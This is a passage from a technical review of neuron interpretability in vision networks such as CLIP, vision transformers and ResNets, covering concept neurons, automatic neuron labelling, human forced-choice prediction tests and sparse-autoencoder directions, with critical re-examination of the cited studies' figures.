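with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. The smallest networks had about 40,000 neurons and the largest about 600,000. With α = 0.6, 15 times as many neurons give only about five times as many shared ones, so the proportion that is shared falls to a third. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no trend, so the procedure doesn't create the pattern by itself.

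Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model based on superposition. In this model, a network represents each of the most important features with its own neuron and the rest with neurons that mix several features. Two networks trained separately have neurons for the same important features but mix the others differently, so the mixed neurons have no match in the other network. As a network grows, more features get their own neuron, but the number of mixed features grows faster.

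The model predicts that shared neurons are easier to interpret, and the group tested this with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that can read images. The group gave GPT-5.4 the 20 top-activating images for each neuron, with their activity maps, and asked it to judge whether one visual feature explained them all. The proportion of neurons judged to have a single feature rose with model size among shared OpenCLIP neurons and fell among the others. The results for DINOv2 were similar. DINOv3 was an exception to the growth law, with no clear trend in the number of matches, perhaps because its training constrains the intermediate layers.

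If this is right, matched neurons are a biased sample because they are the cleanest neurons in the network, and a gallery of them makes the network look easier to interpret than it is. We also can't learn from the study how much convolutional networks and transformers have in common, because every network in its vision experiments was a transformer.

### CLIP's convolutional version

Comparisons between architectures are hard to interpret when the networks also had different training data. CLIP is a better-controlled case. OpenAI trained it on captioned images from the internet. One network turns the image into a vector, another turns the caption into a vector, and training makes the vectors of matching images and captions point in similar directions. The similarity between the two vectors also serves as the class score.

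OpenAI released CLIP with both convolutional and transformer image networks. If a kind of neuron occurs in both versions but not in transformers trained as ImageNet classifiers, it is more likely to result from CLIP's training on captioned images than from the architecture.

Goh, Cammarata and colleagues studied the convolutional version in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), using synthetic and top-activating images. Their best-known example is a neuron that responds to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing, and to an image of the written word "spider". For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, they also sorted by hand several hundred images spanning the range of its activity, much as Cammarata had done for the curve detector. Photographs of Trump activated it most, and some of his political associates activated it more weakly.

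The written names are the most convincing part of this evidence. A photograph of a spider and the letters of its name share no shapes, so a neuron that detected only legs or webs could not respond to both. The group also showed that the link between words and objects affects CLIP's decisions. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

### Concept neurons in the transformer version

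Ghiasi and colleagues looked for similar neurons in the transformer version of CLIP. They call one neuron in layer 10 a neuron for morbidity. Its synthetic image resembles skulls and tombstones, and its top photographs show bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. They link another neuron in the same layer to music. Its synthetic image contains a disco ball, and its photographs include boomboxes, loudspeakers, a record player and a performer.

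Some neurons seem to respond to how a picture is arranged. One in layer 5 prefers images with several sharply divided panels, such as two views of an airport side by side. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that it helps match images to captions like "before and after". Another neuron responds to views from above, and a third to many copies of one object. The synthetic image for the third shows a crowd of people, and the photographs are needed to see that the repetition matters more than the people.

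Ghiasi and colleagues report that they didn't find concept neurons in transformers trained only as classifiers. Together with the results from the convolutional CLIP, this suggests that training on captioned images produces concept neurons in either architecture. But the evidence is weaker for the transformer. Ghiasi and colleagues chose the examples, showed seven of the ten top photographs for each of the two concepts, and didn't count how many neurons in either kind of network respond to a concept. They also used only ImageNet photographs, so we don't know whether the music neuron would respond to the written word "music". CLIP's training images also differ from ImageNet's, so the captions may not be the only cause.

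### Following a neuron to the output

All of this evidence concerns what activates a neuron. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, instead studied how neurons affect CLIP's output. They worked mainly with ViT-B/32, a transformer version of CLIP.

A feed-forward neuron can affect the output directly, by adding to the class token, which the skip connections carry to the end. This direct effect is nearly the same for every image. Another approach is to switch the neuron off and measure the total change, but other neurons often hold the same information, and later layers partly make up for the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore followed one route, from the neuron through the later attention heads to the output. They call the contribution along this route the neuron's *second-order effect*:

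φ(I) = Σ [pᵢ(I) · aᵢ(I)] · [P W w]

The sum runs over all tokens i and all heads in later layers. Here pᵢ is the neuron's activity at token i, and aᵢ is the class token's attention weight on that token in a given head. The second bracket doesn't depend on the image. It is the neuron's output weights w, multiplied by the head's matrices W and projected by P into the space that images and captions share. Suppose a neuron has activity 4 at one patch and 1 at another, and a later head attends to them with weights 0.5 and 0.1. The neuron then adds 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.1 times that head's fixed vector to the output.

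To test whether this route matters, they replaced the second-order effects of a whole layer with their averages over about 5,000 images. For layer 9, this reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6 percent. Replacing the activity of the neurons themselves reduced it only to 52.3 percent, because the later layers could compensate. The drop to 29.6 percent shows how much information travels along this route, but it overstates what the network would lose without these neurons, since the calculation doesn't let later layers adjust.

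Each neuron's second-order effect was large for fewer than 2 percent of images. Replacing the effect on the remaining images with its average hardly changed accuracy. The neurons may be less selective than this suggests, because ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, so 2 percent could cover every photograph of 20 classes.

A neuron's effect also points in roughly the same direction across images. In layer 9, one direction for each neuron explained 48.2 percent of the variance of the second-order effects, compared with 11.0 percent for the total effects. Accuracy still dropped very little when the researchers kept only this direction.

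### One neuron, several concepts

Because this direction lies in the space that images and captions share, Gandelsman and colleagues could describe it in words. They wrote it as a weighted sum of a few text vectors. An algorithm picked the texts one at a time, either from the 30,000 most common English words or from about 28,000 image descriptions. For neuron 4 in layer 9, the four leading words were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". For neuron 2914, they were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the leading descriptions mentioned a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a celebrity and the neck folds of a bullmastiff.

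The researchers conclude that single neurons correspond to several concepts, often unrelated ones. They support this with examples but don't count how many concepts a typical neuron has. The lists of words don't provide that count either. It took 128 texts per neuron to come close to the original accuracy, but the shared space has only 512 dimensions, so 128 texts chosen from tens of thousands might approximate even a meaningless direction fairly well.

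They also tested whether the overlaps affect CLIP's decisions. If one neuron responds to both cars and boats, a car in the picture should also push the output a little towards "yacht". To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, they took the 100 neurons that best separate the two class names and collected the 25 words that those neurons weight most. A language model wrote scene descriptions that combined a dog with these words, without mentioning deer, and an image generator made 100 pictures from them. The table gives the number of pictures that fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs. In the other columns, the words came from randomly chosen neurons, from the words closest to the difference between the two class names, or from the neurons' total effects.

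| Pictures misclassified (of 100) | Random neurons | Closest words | Total effects | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog as deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird as frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship as automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Ship as truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Horse as automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.3 |

Most pictures didn't fool CLIP, and for birds and horses the runs varied so much that the lead over the next-best method is uncertain. Still, the words found in the neurons worked best in every row, so the overlaps have some effect on decisions. A single neuron's contribution is small, and the neurons' other meanings probably tend to cancel out. The researchers' segmentation test fits this explanation. They averaged the activity maps of the 200 neurons most closely aligned with a class name, and the averaged map separated object from background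 correctly in 78.1 percent of pixels, compared with 69.6 percent for raw attention.

The difference between a concept neuron and a polysemantic one is less clear than it sounds. Both respond to things that look nothing alike, and we call the neuron a concept neuron if we can find a word for what those things have in common. Limousines, yachts, pinstriped suits and celebrities could all count as "luxury", though the bullmastiff could not. Dravid and colleagues make the same point with a neuron for cats and dogs, which has one meaning if we think of them as mammals and two if we think of them as separate species.

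### Labelling neurons automatically

A person can't inspect tens of thousands of neurons, so researchers have automated the labelling. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017 for convolutional networks, uses photographs in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts. For each neuron, it finds the level of activity that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions. It enlarges the activity map to the size of the photograph and compares the area above this level with the outlines of every concept, over the whole dataset:

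IoU = (area in both) / (area in at least one)

For example, if the neuron is active on 300 pixels, wheels cover 500, and the two overlap on 200, the score is 200/600 = 0.33. The neuron gets the label of the best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. With this low cut-off, a neuron can be labelled a wheel detector even if it misses most wheels. The method can find only concepts that someone has outlined. It also assumes that activity at a position reflects the image content there, which is less certain in a transformer.

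CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, needs no outlines. It runs a set of unlabelled photographs through the network and records how strongly each one activates a neuron. CLIP then scores how well each photograph matches each word on a long list. The neuron's label is the word whose scores best follow the neuron's activity, with most weight on the photographs that activate it most. Anyone can add a new concept by adding a word. But the method compares whole photographs, so it may label a grass neuron "sheep" if the photographs of grass usually contain sheep. And if we use it on a CLIP network, any confusion between two concepts in CLIP can affect both the neuron and its label.

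*From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers and describes a progression from colours to classes, consistent with the synthetic images of Ghiasi and colleagues. It also cites earlier work on transformers which found that the early and middle layers encode fewer concepts than the last layer, and that the concepts in those earlier layers fit poorly into the categories of WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. A method that labels neurons from a list of nouns would therefore probably do worst in the layers where neurons respond to textures and simple patterns.

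Dravid and colleagues measured how well automatic descriptions of neurons predict their activity in a transformer. GPT-5.4 described what each neuron responds to, based on the 20 images that activated it most. It was then given ten new images, the next five in the ranking and five random ones from the half that activated the neuron less, and had to pick out those that activate the neuron. Over five sets of 100 randomly chosen neurons in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, it classified 79 percent of the images correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It missed 30 percent of the activating images, although these ranked just below the 20 used for the description.

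### Why a label can fit the top images only

This test omits the images between the top 25 and the less active half, and a label is most likely to fail on those omitted images. Suppose a neuron has activity 10 for each of 20 photographs of musical equipment and activity 3 for each of 2,000 photographs of other round, shiny objects. Its top 20 images all show musical equipment, so any method that uses only these images will label it "music". But the equipment accounts for 200 units of activity and the other objects for 6,000, so the label covers about 3 percent of the activity the neuron passes to the next layer.

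Real neurons show signs of this. When Dravid and colleagues increased the number of top images given to GPT-5.4 from 2 to 50, it judged fewer neurons to have a single feature. This happened for both shared and unshared neurons, and the gap between the two groups stayed about the same. Gandelsman and colleagues likewise found that the top 50 images for a neuron began to show concepts that its four leading descriptions did not cover. Network Dissection can't detect the problem because it excludes 99.5 percent of positions before it starts.

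Dravid and colleagues ranked the images by a neuron's average activity over all patches. Photographs where the neuron is weakly active everywhere could therefore rank above those where it responds strongly to a small object at one patch.

### Abstract concepts built from concrete ones

The morbidity neuron could work in at least two ways. It could respond to a general property that skulls, tombstones and zombies share, or it could add up the outputs of separate detectors for skulls, tombstones and so on. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, provide indirect evidence for the second. They propose that a transformer recognises an abstract concept through concrete things that stand for it, such as fire for anger.

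They used icons, which have little background. For each type of icon, they tested 100 abstract concepts with ten icons per concept. They studied transcoder features rather than neurons. These features are learned directions that together approximate the output of a feed-forward layer. For each icon, they traced credit for the concept's score backwards through an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, giving each feature a share in proportion to its positive contributions.

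Features for colours, shapes and textures received most of the credit in every layer, while the shares for objects and abstract meanings grew with depth. When the researchers added strong noise to the features on paths that carried half of the credit, the probability of the correct concept fell about sevenfold. Noise on a matched random selection had a far smaller effect. Three people judged whether the concrete labels were related to the abstract concept in a specific way, as fire is to anger. Where a majority agreed, they found such a relation for 74.6 percent of the links, compared with 22.9 percent when the researchers paired the labels with the wrong concept.

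This makes it plausible that the morbidity neuron sums concrete cues, but it doesn't confirm or refute the claim that single neurons represent concepts, because Ding and colleagues didn't test single neurons. Their labelling also hides features with several meanings, because each label is chosen to fit the icon at hand. For example, a feature that responds to both red things and circles gets the label "red" for a red icon without a circle. They also traced only positive contributions, so their results leave out features that count against a concept.

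Their results on written words are more relevant to the comparison with Goh and colleagues. The convolutional CLIP has neurons that respond to both a thing and its written name. In the CLIP transformer, the credit for icons that consist mainly of the concept's name followed a distinct route, from simple visual features to features for text. The transformer evidently processes things and their written names differently for at least part of the way. The researchers traced every route back from the same score, so we can't tell whether the routes meet in a single neuron before that score. The route through text features was much weaker in DINOv2, a transformer trained without captions.

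## Whether people can predict what a neuron responds to

A label such as "gravel" is a prediction about which photographs will excite a neuron. If the pictures behind the label are informative, a person who has studied them should be able to predict how the neuron will respond to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) based an experiment on this idea in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, and later studies extended it to transformers.

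### The forced choice

The participant sees nine images that excite a neuron strongly on one side of a screen and nine that excite it least on the other. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the neuron's range of responses, and the participant chooses the one that excites the neuron. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Participants don't have to name the feature, so the test also works for neurons that respond to something we have no word for.

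Borowski and colleagues used channels of InceptionV1 and averaged each channel's values over all positions. In their main experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 channels, 36 of them chosen at random. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made by the method from *Feature Visualization*. A second experiment tested ten other experts and 13 people without this background, and varied the number of reference images.

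| Correct answers (%) | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, nine images of each kind | 92 | 82 |
| Second experiment, nine images of each kind | 91 | 72 |
| Second experiment, one exciting image only | 73 | 64 |

Participants were close to chance without reference images. Synthetic images therefore help, but photographs help more. Participants also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. Experts did no better than laypeople. Channels that the researchers had picked for their clear pictures were at most slightly easier than random ones.

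This is awkward for activation maximisation, which is supposed to isolate what causes the activation. One possible reason is that the synthetic images lie far outside the range of photographs, since they excited the channels about ten times as strongly as photographs did. Stopping the optimiser when activation reached the level photographs produce didn't help, because the images then had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognisable.

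With photographs, people may also be able to predict the activation without knowing its cause, because the correct photograph comes from the same end of the same ranking as the exciting references. If a channel's top photographs mostly show dogs, choosing the dog gives the right answer whether the channel responds to fur, to ears or to the grass that dogs stand on.

### Covering part of a photograph

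Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, prevented this shortcut by showing participants two copies of the same photograph, which strongly excited an InceptionV1 channel. They covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each copy, about a sixth of the image, placing it where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the channel more, so they needed to know which part of the photograph mattered to the channel.

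A separate group of 50 online participants saw each type of reference image. Participants chose correctly in 67 percent of trials with synthetic images, and in 66 or 67 percent with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Those who saw no reference images still chose correctly in 60 percent of trials.

That 60 percent is not so surprising, because these channels often respond to objects, and always choosing the copy in which the main object is uncovered gives 63 percent. The pictures add six or seven percentage points to what people can work out from the photograph alone. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants, so inattention doesn't explain the low scores.

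Photographs no longer do better than synthetic images here, which suggests that some of their earlier lead came from matching whole scenes. But synthetic images don't do better than photographs either, even though this tests the one thing they are meant to be good at. The test is imprecise, because a large square may cover only part of the decisive feature, or cover other things along with it. Accuracy tended to rise when the two copies differed more in activation.

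### Nine networks

The first comparison across architectures came from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They returned to the original test with two different photographs and used it on nine networks:

- GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-B, which are convolutional
- a "robust" ResNet-50, trained to withstand tiny changes designed to fool it
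- ViT-B/32
- a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32 trained like CLIP on 400 million captioned images

The study drew 84 neurons at random from each network, and 30 people judged each neuron. With photographs as references, participants were right about 80 percent of the time for every network, including 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, and participants did no better with larger networks or with networks trained on more data. They were right less often for ConvNeXt and ViT, the newest designs, than for GoogLeNet, the oldest.

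Synthetic images were again less useful than photographs for all seven convolutional networks. They worked significantly better for the robust ResNet-50 than for any other network except GoogLeNet, for which researchers had originally tuned the method. With synthetic images, participants' more confident answers were more often correct for at most two networks.

Zimmermann and colleagues did not test synthetic images for the two transformers. They considered the procedure of Ghiasi and colleagues but rejected it because it adds strong noise to the image, which they thought made it a random search for images that excite the neuron. When they reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible. Calling the procedure a random search goes a bit far, since every step still follows the gradient and the noise fades to zero by the end. The 80 percent for ViT-B/32 applies only to top-activating photographs,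 so the study doesn't show whether people learn anything from a transformer's synthetic images.

In the two networks trained like CLIP, one convolutional and one a transformer, neurons in later layers were clearly easier to predict than those in earlier layers. The trend was much weaker in the ResNet and the ViT trained on ImageNet, so it probably comes from the training data or the captions rather than the architecture.

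### Replacing the participants with a formula

The nine-network study covered 767 neurons and cost about 12,000 dollars, mostly in payments to participants. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a network trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

Write q₊ for the new photograph that excites the neuron and q₋ for the one that doesn't, and E₊ and E₋ for the two sets of references. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The formula compares how much better each photograph matches the exciting set than the other one:

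D = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)] − [s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)]

A sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns αD into the probability of a correct choice. The constant α sets how steeply the probability changes with D, and the researchers fitted it to 5 percent of the human data. The neuron's score is the average probability over 20 pairs of photographs.

They give α as 0.16. The similarities lie between −1 and 1, so D can't exceed 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 can't give a score above 0.66. Since they report scores of 0.99, they presumably divide by 0.16. Suppose q₊ has similarities of 0.5 to the exciting set and 0.3 to the other set, and q₋ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then D = 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3, and dividing by 0.16 gives a 0.87 probability of a correct choice.

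The scores correlate with the human ones at 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across single neurons. With only 30 answers per neuron, chance variation would limit the single-neuron correlation to about 0.82. To test predictions made in advance, the researchers picked the 42 untested neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then ran the test with 236 new participants. The high-scoring group had an average predicted score of 0.99 in both networks, and the low-scoring group had 0.63 and 0.59. The participants' results came close to these figures, so the formula can identify neurons that people can't interpret without anyone having to look at them first.

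Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have lower average scores. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) attributes the differences between networks mainly to a tail of neurons that are very hard to interpret, which the 2024 work links to superposition. The typical neurons in two networks can therefore be equally easy to read even if one network has more unreadable neurons. A sample of 84 neurons would barely show this difference. If 2 percent of a network's neurons are unreadable, the sample contains fewer than two of them on average.

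### Right answers by elimination

Some participants in the 2020 experiment said they solved trials by exclusion. For example, if the reference images that excite the neuron least all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, a participant can conclude that the other photograph is the answer without understanding the reference images on its side of the screen.

Colin and colleagues tested how well people do without the exciting references. For ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, they replaced these nine images with ones from the middle of each neuron's ranking, around place 25,000 out of 50,000, and kept the least exciting references. If the test measured only how well people understand what excites a neuron, accuracy should have dropped to 50 percent. It was 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 (95 percent interval 58.1 to 62.0) and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32 (51.3 to 55.9).

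Borowski and colleagues couldn't have found this with their control condition, because they removed both sets of references, including the one that makes elimination possible.

The automated score has the same weakness, as we can see by rearranging its formula:

D = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₋, E₊)] + [s(q₋, E₋) − s(q₊, E₋)]

The second bracket, which contributes 0.15 in the example above, doesn't involve the exciting references. If those references were equally similar to both photographs, the first bracket would be zero, but the formula would still give a 72 percent chance of a correct choice. The formula's close agreement with human scores doesn't resolve this problem, because those scores also include correct choices made by elimination. However, researchers could compute the second bracket separately for all 835 networks and estimate a baseline for each without recruiting participants.

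### Whether the ranking reverses

Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline from its accuracy in the 2023 study and conclude that this reverses the ranking of the two networks. They report gains of 23 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 27 for ViT-B/32, although they write them as percentages.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the 2023 study (%) | 83 | 80 |
| Accuracy with uninformative references (%) | 60.0 | 53.6 |
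| Gain (percentage points) | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Gain as a share of the largest possible gain (%) | 57.5 | 56.9 |

The rounded figures give 26.4 for ViT-B/32, not the printed 27. Rounding can explain the difference, because an exact accuracy between 80.1 and 80.5 percent would give 27.

Subtraction correctly measures how many points the exciting images add in this test. It is a worse measure of how well people understand the neurons, because it doesn't account for the 100 percent ceiling. ResNet-50 starts at 60.0 percent, so it can gain at most 40 points, while ViT-B/32 can gain up to 46.4.

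The usual correction for guessing takes the ceiling into account. Assume that understanding and elimination succeed independently of each other. A participant then goes wrong only if both fail and the guess is wrong too, and the share of trials that people solve by understanding is

(accuracy − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

This gives the last row of the table, where the two networks are practically tied and ResNet-50 is ahead by a hair.

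The independence of elimination and understanding is also a guess. The neurons that are easy to solve by elimination may also be the easy ones to understand. In the extreme case, everyone who eliminated correctly would have understood the neuron anyway, so we should correct only for blind guessing, and ResNet-50 would lead by 66 to 60 percent. The order of the networks therefore depends on an assumption that neither study tested.

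The data are too noisy to show whether ViT-B/32 or ResNet-50 does better. After subtraction, ViT-B/32 leads by 3.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.3 to 7.1 if every answer is treated as independent. The true interval is wider because answers about the same neuron resemble one another. ResNet-50's original three-point lead was at least as uncertain. Zimmermann and colleagues had planned the 2023 study around differences of ten points, the smallest they thought mattered in practice.

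The accuracies and the baselines come from different studies, so any difference between the two groups of participants affects the result. The baseline could also be too low if images from the middle of the ranking mislead people who try to match them. It could be too high if people study the images that excite the neuron least more closely when the other images make no sense.

The control experiment shows that raw scores from this test aren't comparable across the nine networks, although only two have a measured baseline, but not that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret than ResNet-50. A better comparison would run both versions of the test on the same neurons, with participants from the same pool. Colin and colleagues dropped the forced choice for their main study, which compares learned directions in six transformers.

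### What the test leaves out

The standard test uses photographs that produce extreme responses in a neuron. In the 2023 study, the reference images that excite the neuron came from its top 180 among the roughly 1.3 million in ImageNet's training set, and the photograph to be recognised came from the next 20. Each ImageNet class has about 1,300 training photographs, so all 200 could come from one class, and people could then pick the right photograph just by matching the class.

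Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP-trained version, using less extreme photographs and the same references. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still excites the neuron more than 99 percent of the others do. With synthetic references, it fell almost to chance. The drop was large for many neurons that had been easy before. They checked whether the neurons might respond to something else at these levels, but found that activations tail off smoothly, without a separate group of strong responses at the end. They didn't repeat the harder test on a transformer.

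We would expect this given the "music" neuron in the previous section, whose label fits its top 20 images and almost nothing else. It also gives some practical support to the argument by Geirhos and colleagues that a neuron's highest and lowest values don't determine the values in between.

Borowski and colleagues measured channels before the ReLU, so the photographs that activate a channel least give values far below zero. The ReLU then sets all negative values to zero, and later layers receive the same value whether the original was slightly or strongly negative. Participants can therefore score points for recognising a difference that the ReLU removes.

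In a transformer, it matters whether researchers measure a neuron before or after the GELU, because the GELU's output is lowest for mildly negative inputs. If they rank images by the value after the GELU, the "least exciting" images are those that produce mildly negative inputs rather than the most negative ones. These images would probably have less in common, which would make elimination harder. This might partly explain why the baseline was lower for ViT-B/32 than for ResNet-50, although that is only a conjecture.

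The choice of neurons also favours the transformer. In most of the convolutional networks, Zimmermann and colleagues sampled convolution layers, normalisation layers and the outputs of blocks with skip connections. In the transformers, they followed Ghiasi and colleagues and sampled only the feed-forward layers. The 80 percent for ViT-B/32 therefore covers only the layers already known to be the easiest to interpret.

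Finally, the test covers only what excites a neuron, so a person could get every trial right without knowing what the neuron does for the classification. Because neurons are sampled at random, one that hardly affects any class score counts as much as one that strongly affects many. Borowski and colleagues cite 2018 work by Morcos and others suggesting that easily understood neurons may even matter less to the network. The same format could directly test whether people understand a neuron's role in classification. Participants would see the neuron's images and two photographs that the network classifies correctly, and would choose the photograph whose class score falls further when the neuron is switched off.

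## Learned directions in place of neurons

People may fail to predict a neuron's response because the pictures are poor or because the neuron doesn't stand for any one thing. Better pictures won't help in the second case, so researchers have started to look for features in learned directions instead of single neurons.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Under superposition, the directions of different features overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons but three features, with these directions:

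- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (0, 1)
- fern: (0.6, 0.8)

The first neuron responds to cats and ferns, and the second to cars and ferns. Both are polysemantic, although each feature has its own direction.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions without being told what they stand for. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* gives the formula for a widely used version, called TopK:

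z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x contains the layer's d activations for one token, and b is a learned offset. The matrix W_enc turns the activations into f scores, where f is usually several times larger than d. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the autoencoder adds up the directions whose scores were kept, weighted by those scores, to get x̂. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to bring x̂ close to x over many tokens. Researchers choose f and k in advance.

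In the example, a fern patch with strength 5 gives x = (3, 4), and neither neuron's value is enough by itself to identify the fern. If b is zero and the encoder uses the three directions above, the scores for cat, car and fern are 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, only the fern's score remains, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4) exactly.

The method fails if a patch contains a cat with strength 3 and a car with strength 4, because their sum is also (3, 4) and the autoencoder would detect a fern instead. The autoencoder, like superposition, therefore relies on overlapping features rarely occurring together.

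### Are transformers more polysemantic?

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* states that vision transformers are more polysemantic than convolutional networks, and cites three works. Two of them, by Elhage and colleagues, are a 2021 framework for analysing small language transformers and a 2022 study of superposition in toy networks trained on artificial data. Neither measures neurons in image classifiers, so only the third could support the comparison.

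Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, compared convolutional networks with vision transformers. They collected the images that activate each neuron most strongly, cropped them to the relevant part, and used a second network such as CLIP to turn each crop into a vector. A neuron's *clarity* is the average cosine similarity between these vectors. To measure polysemanticity, they split the images into two clusters, added up the vectors in each cluster, and subtracted the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. If one cluster shows dogs and the other cars, and the sums have a similarity of 0.3, the neuron scores 0.7. Both measures agreed fairly well with people's judgments, with correlations above 0.74.

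The ResNets had clearer neurons than the vision transformers. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU, which ties a strong activation to a specific pattern in the input and is absent from many transformers.

However, they measured only the penultimate layer. In a ResNet, that layer's values come from ReLUs. In ViT-B/16, the layer just before the class scores is the normalised class token, and we have no particular reason to expect its coordinates to align with features. If they used that layer, the comparison shows that token coordinates are hard to interpret, as we would expect, but does not show whether the feed-forward neurons are too.

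Dreyer and colleagues also cropped images differently for the two kinds of network. For ResNets, they used a relevance method to find the part of each image that activated the neuron. That method wasn't available for transformers, so they used enlarged activity maps. A less accurate crop leaves more background in the picture, which lowers clarity even if the neuron is equally selective.

Training also affects how clear neurons are, since a more extensively trained ResNet-50 had clearer neurons than the ordinary version with the same architecture. Transformers may still be more polysemantic, but this is weak evidence for it. For feed-forward neurons, the best evidence is the forced-choice test of Zimmermann and colleagues, which found no clear difference between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32.

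### Neurons against directions

In convolutional networks, individual neurons match recognisable concepts better than random directions do. Bau and colleagues tested this in *Network Dissection* (2017) by rotating the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, in a version trained to recognise places. A rotation keeps all the information in the layer but replaces each channel with a mixture of channels. The number of concepts that the method could match to single units fell as the rotation grew; it would have stayed the same if all directions were equally good. The follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

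Neurons beat random directions, but they may not beat learned ones. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin et al., 2024) compares neurons with learned directions in convolutional networks. Colin and colleagues report that testing only neurons can hide differences between networks, because superposition affects some networks more than others. A network with clear features could therefore do badly in a neuron test if its neurons mix them heavily. The 2024 experiment used a protocol similar to the forced choice, so participants may again have found some answers by elimination.

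For transformers, Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, scored neurons and learned directions in CLIP's ViT-L/14. They rescaled each unit's activations over a set of photographs so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. For every pair of photographs, they multiplied the two rescaled activations to get a weight. The unit's score is the weighted average similarity of the pairs, with DINOv2 supplying the similarities. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. This would give every selective unit a score near zero, so the reported scores must come from a weighted average.)

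The best original neuron in any layer scored 0.01. When an autoencoder had no more directions than the layer had neurons, its best direction scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder. About 90 percent of the directions scored higher than the original neurons.

Much of this gap comes from the rescaling. Suppose a neuron has a value of 4 for ten koala photographs, values around 0 for 990 others, and a minimum of −4. After rescaling, the koalas are at 1 and nearly everything else is at about 0.5. There are so many pairs of unrelated photographs that the koala pairs have less than 0.05% of the total weight, and the neuron scores almost 0. A direction with a value of 4 for the same koalas and exactly 0 for the rest would score close to 1, even though its top ten images are the same. The score is higher for units that are exactly zero most of the time, which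 TopK guarantees.

The "neurons" in this comparison are also coordinates of the class token or of CLIP's final output, not feed-forward neurons. Pach and colleagues tested the score by asking people which of two sets of 16 images was more focused on one thing. People agreed with the score in 79 percent of cases overall, but in only 56 percent when the sets' scores differed by less than 0.1.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* avoids the rescaling problem by using a blind rating. The researchers mixed pictures of neurons and learned directions, 640 per layer, and rated each as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups rated the directions as clearly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. The autoencoders worked on the vectors along the skip connections, so the neurons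 were probably single coordinates of those vectors.

Learned directions are therefore easier to read than a token's coordinates. These studies did not test whether they are also easier to read than the feed-forward neurons, which gave Ghiasi and colleagues legible pictures. One could test this by training an autoencoder on the values after the GELU and repeating the same blind rating.

### Six transformers and 377 participants

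Colin and colleagues used learned directions to compare six vision transformers. ViT-S/16 and the larger ViT-B/16 were supervised, meaning they learned from ImageNet labels. DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP were Base-size *foundation models*, pretrained for use in many different tasks. SigLIP learns from captions, much as CLIP does.

They prepared the features in three steps:

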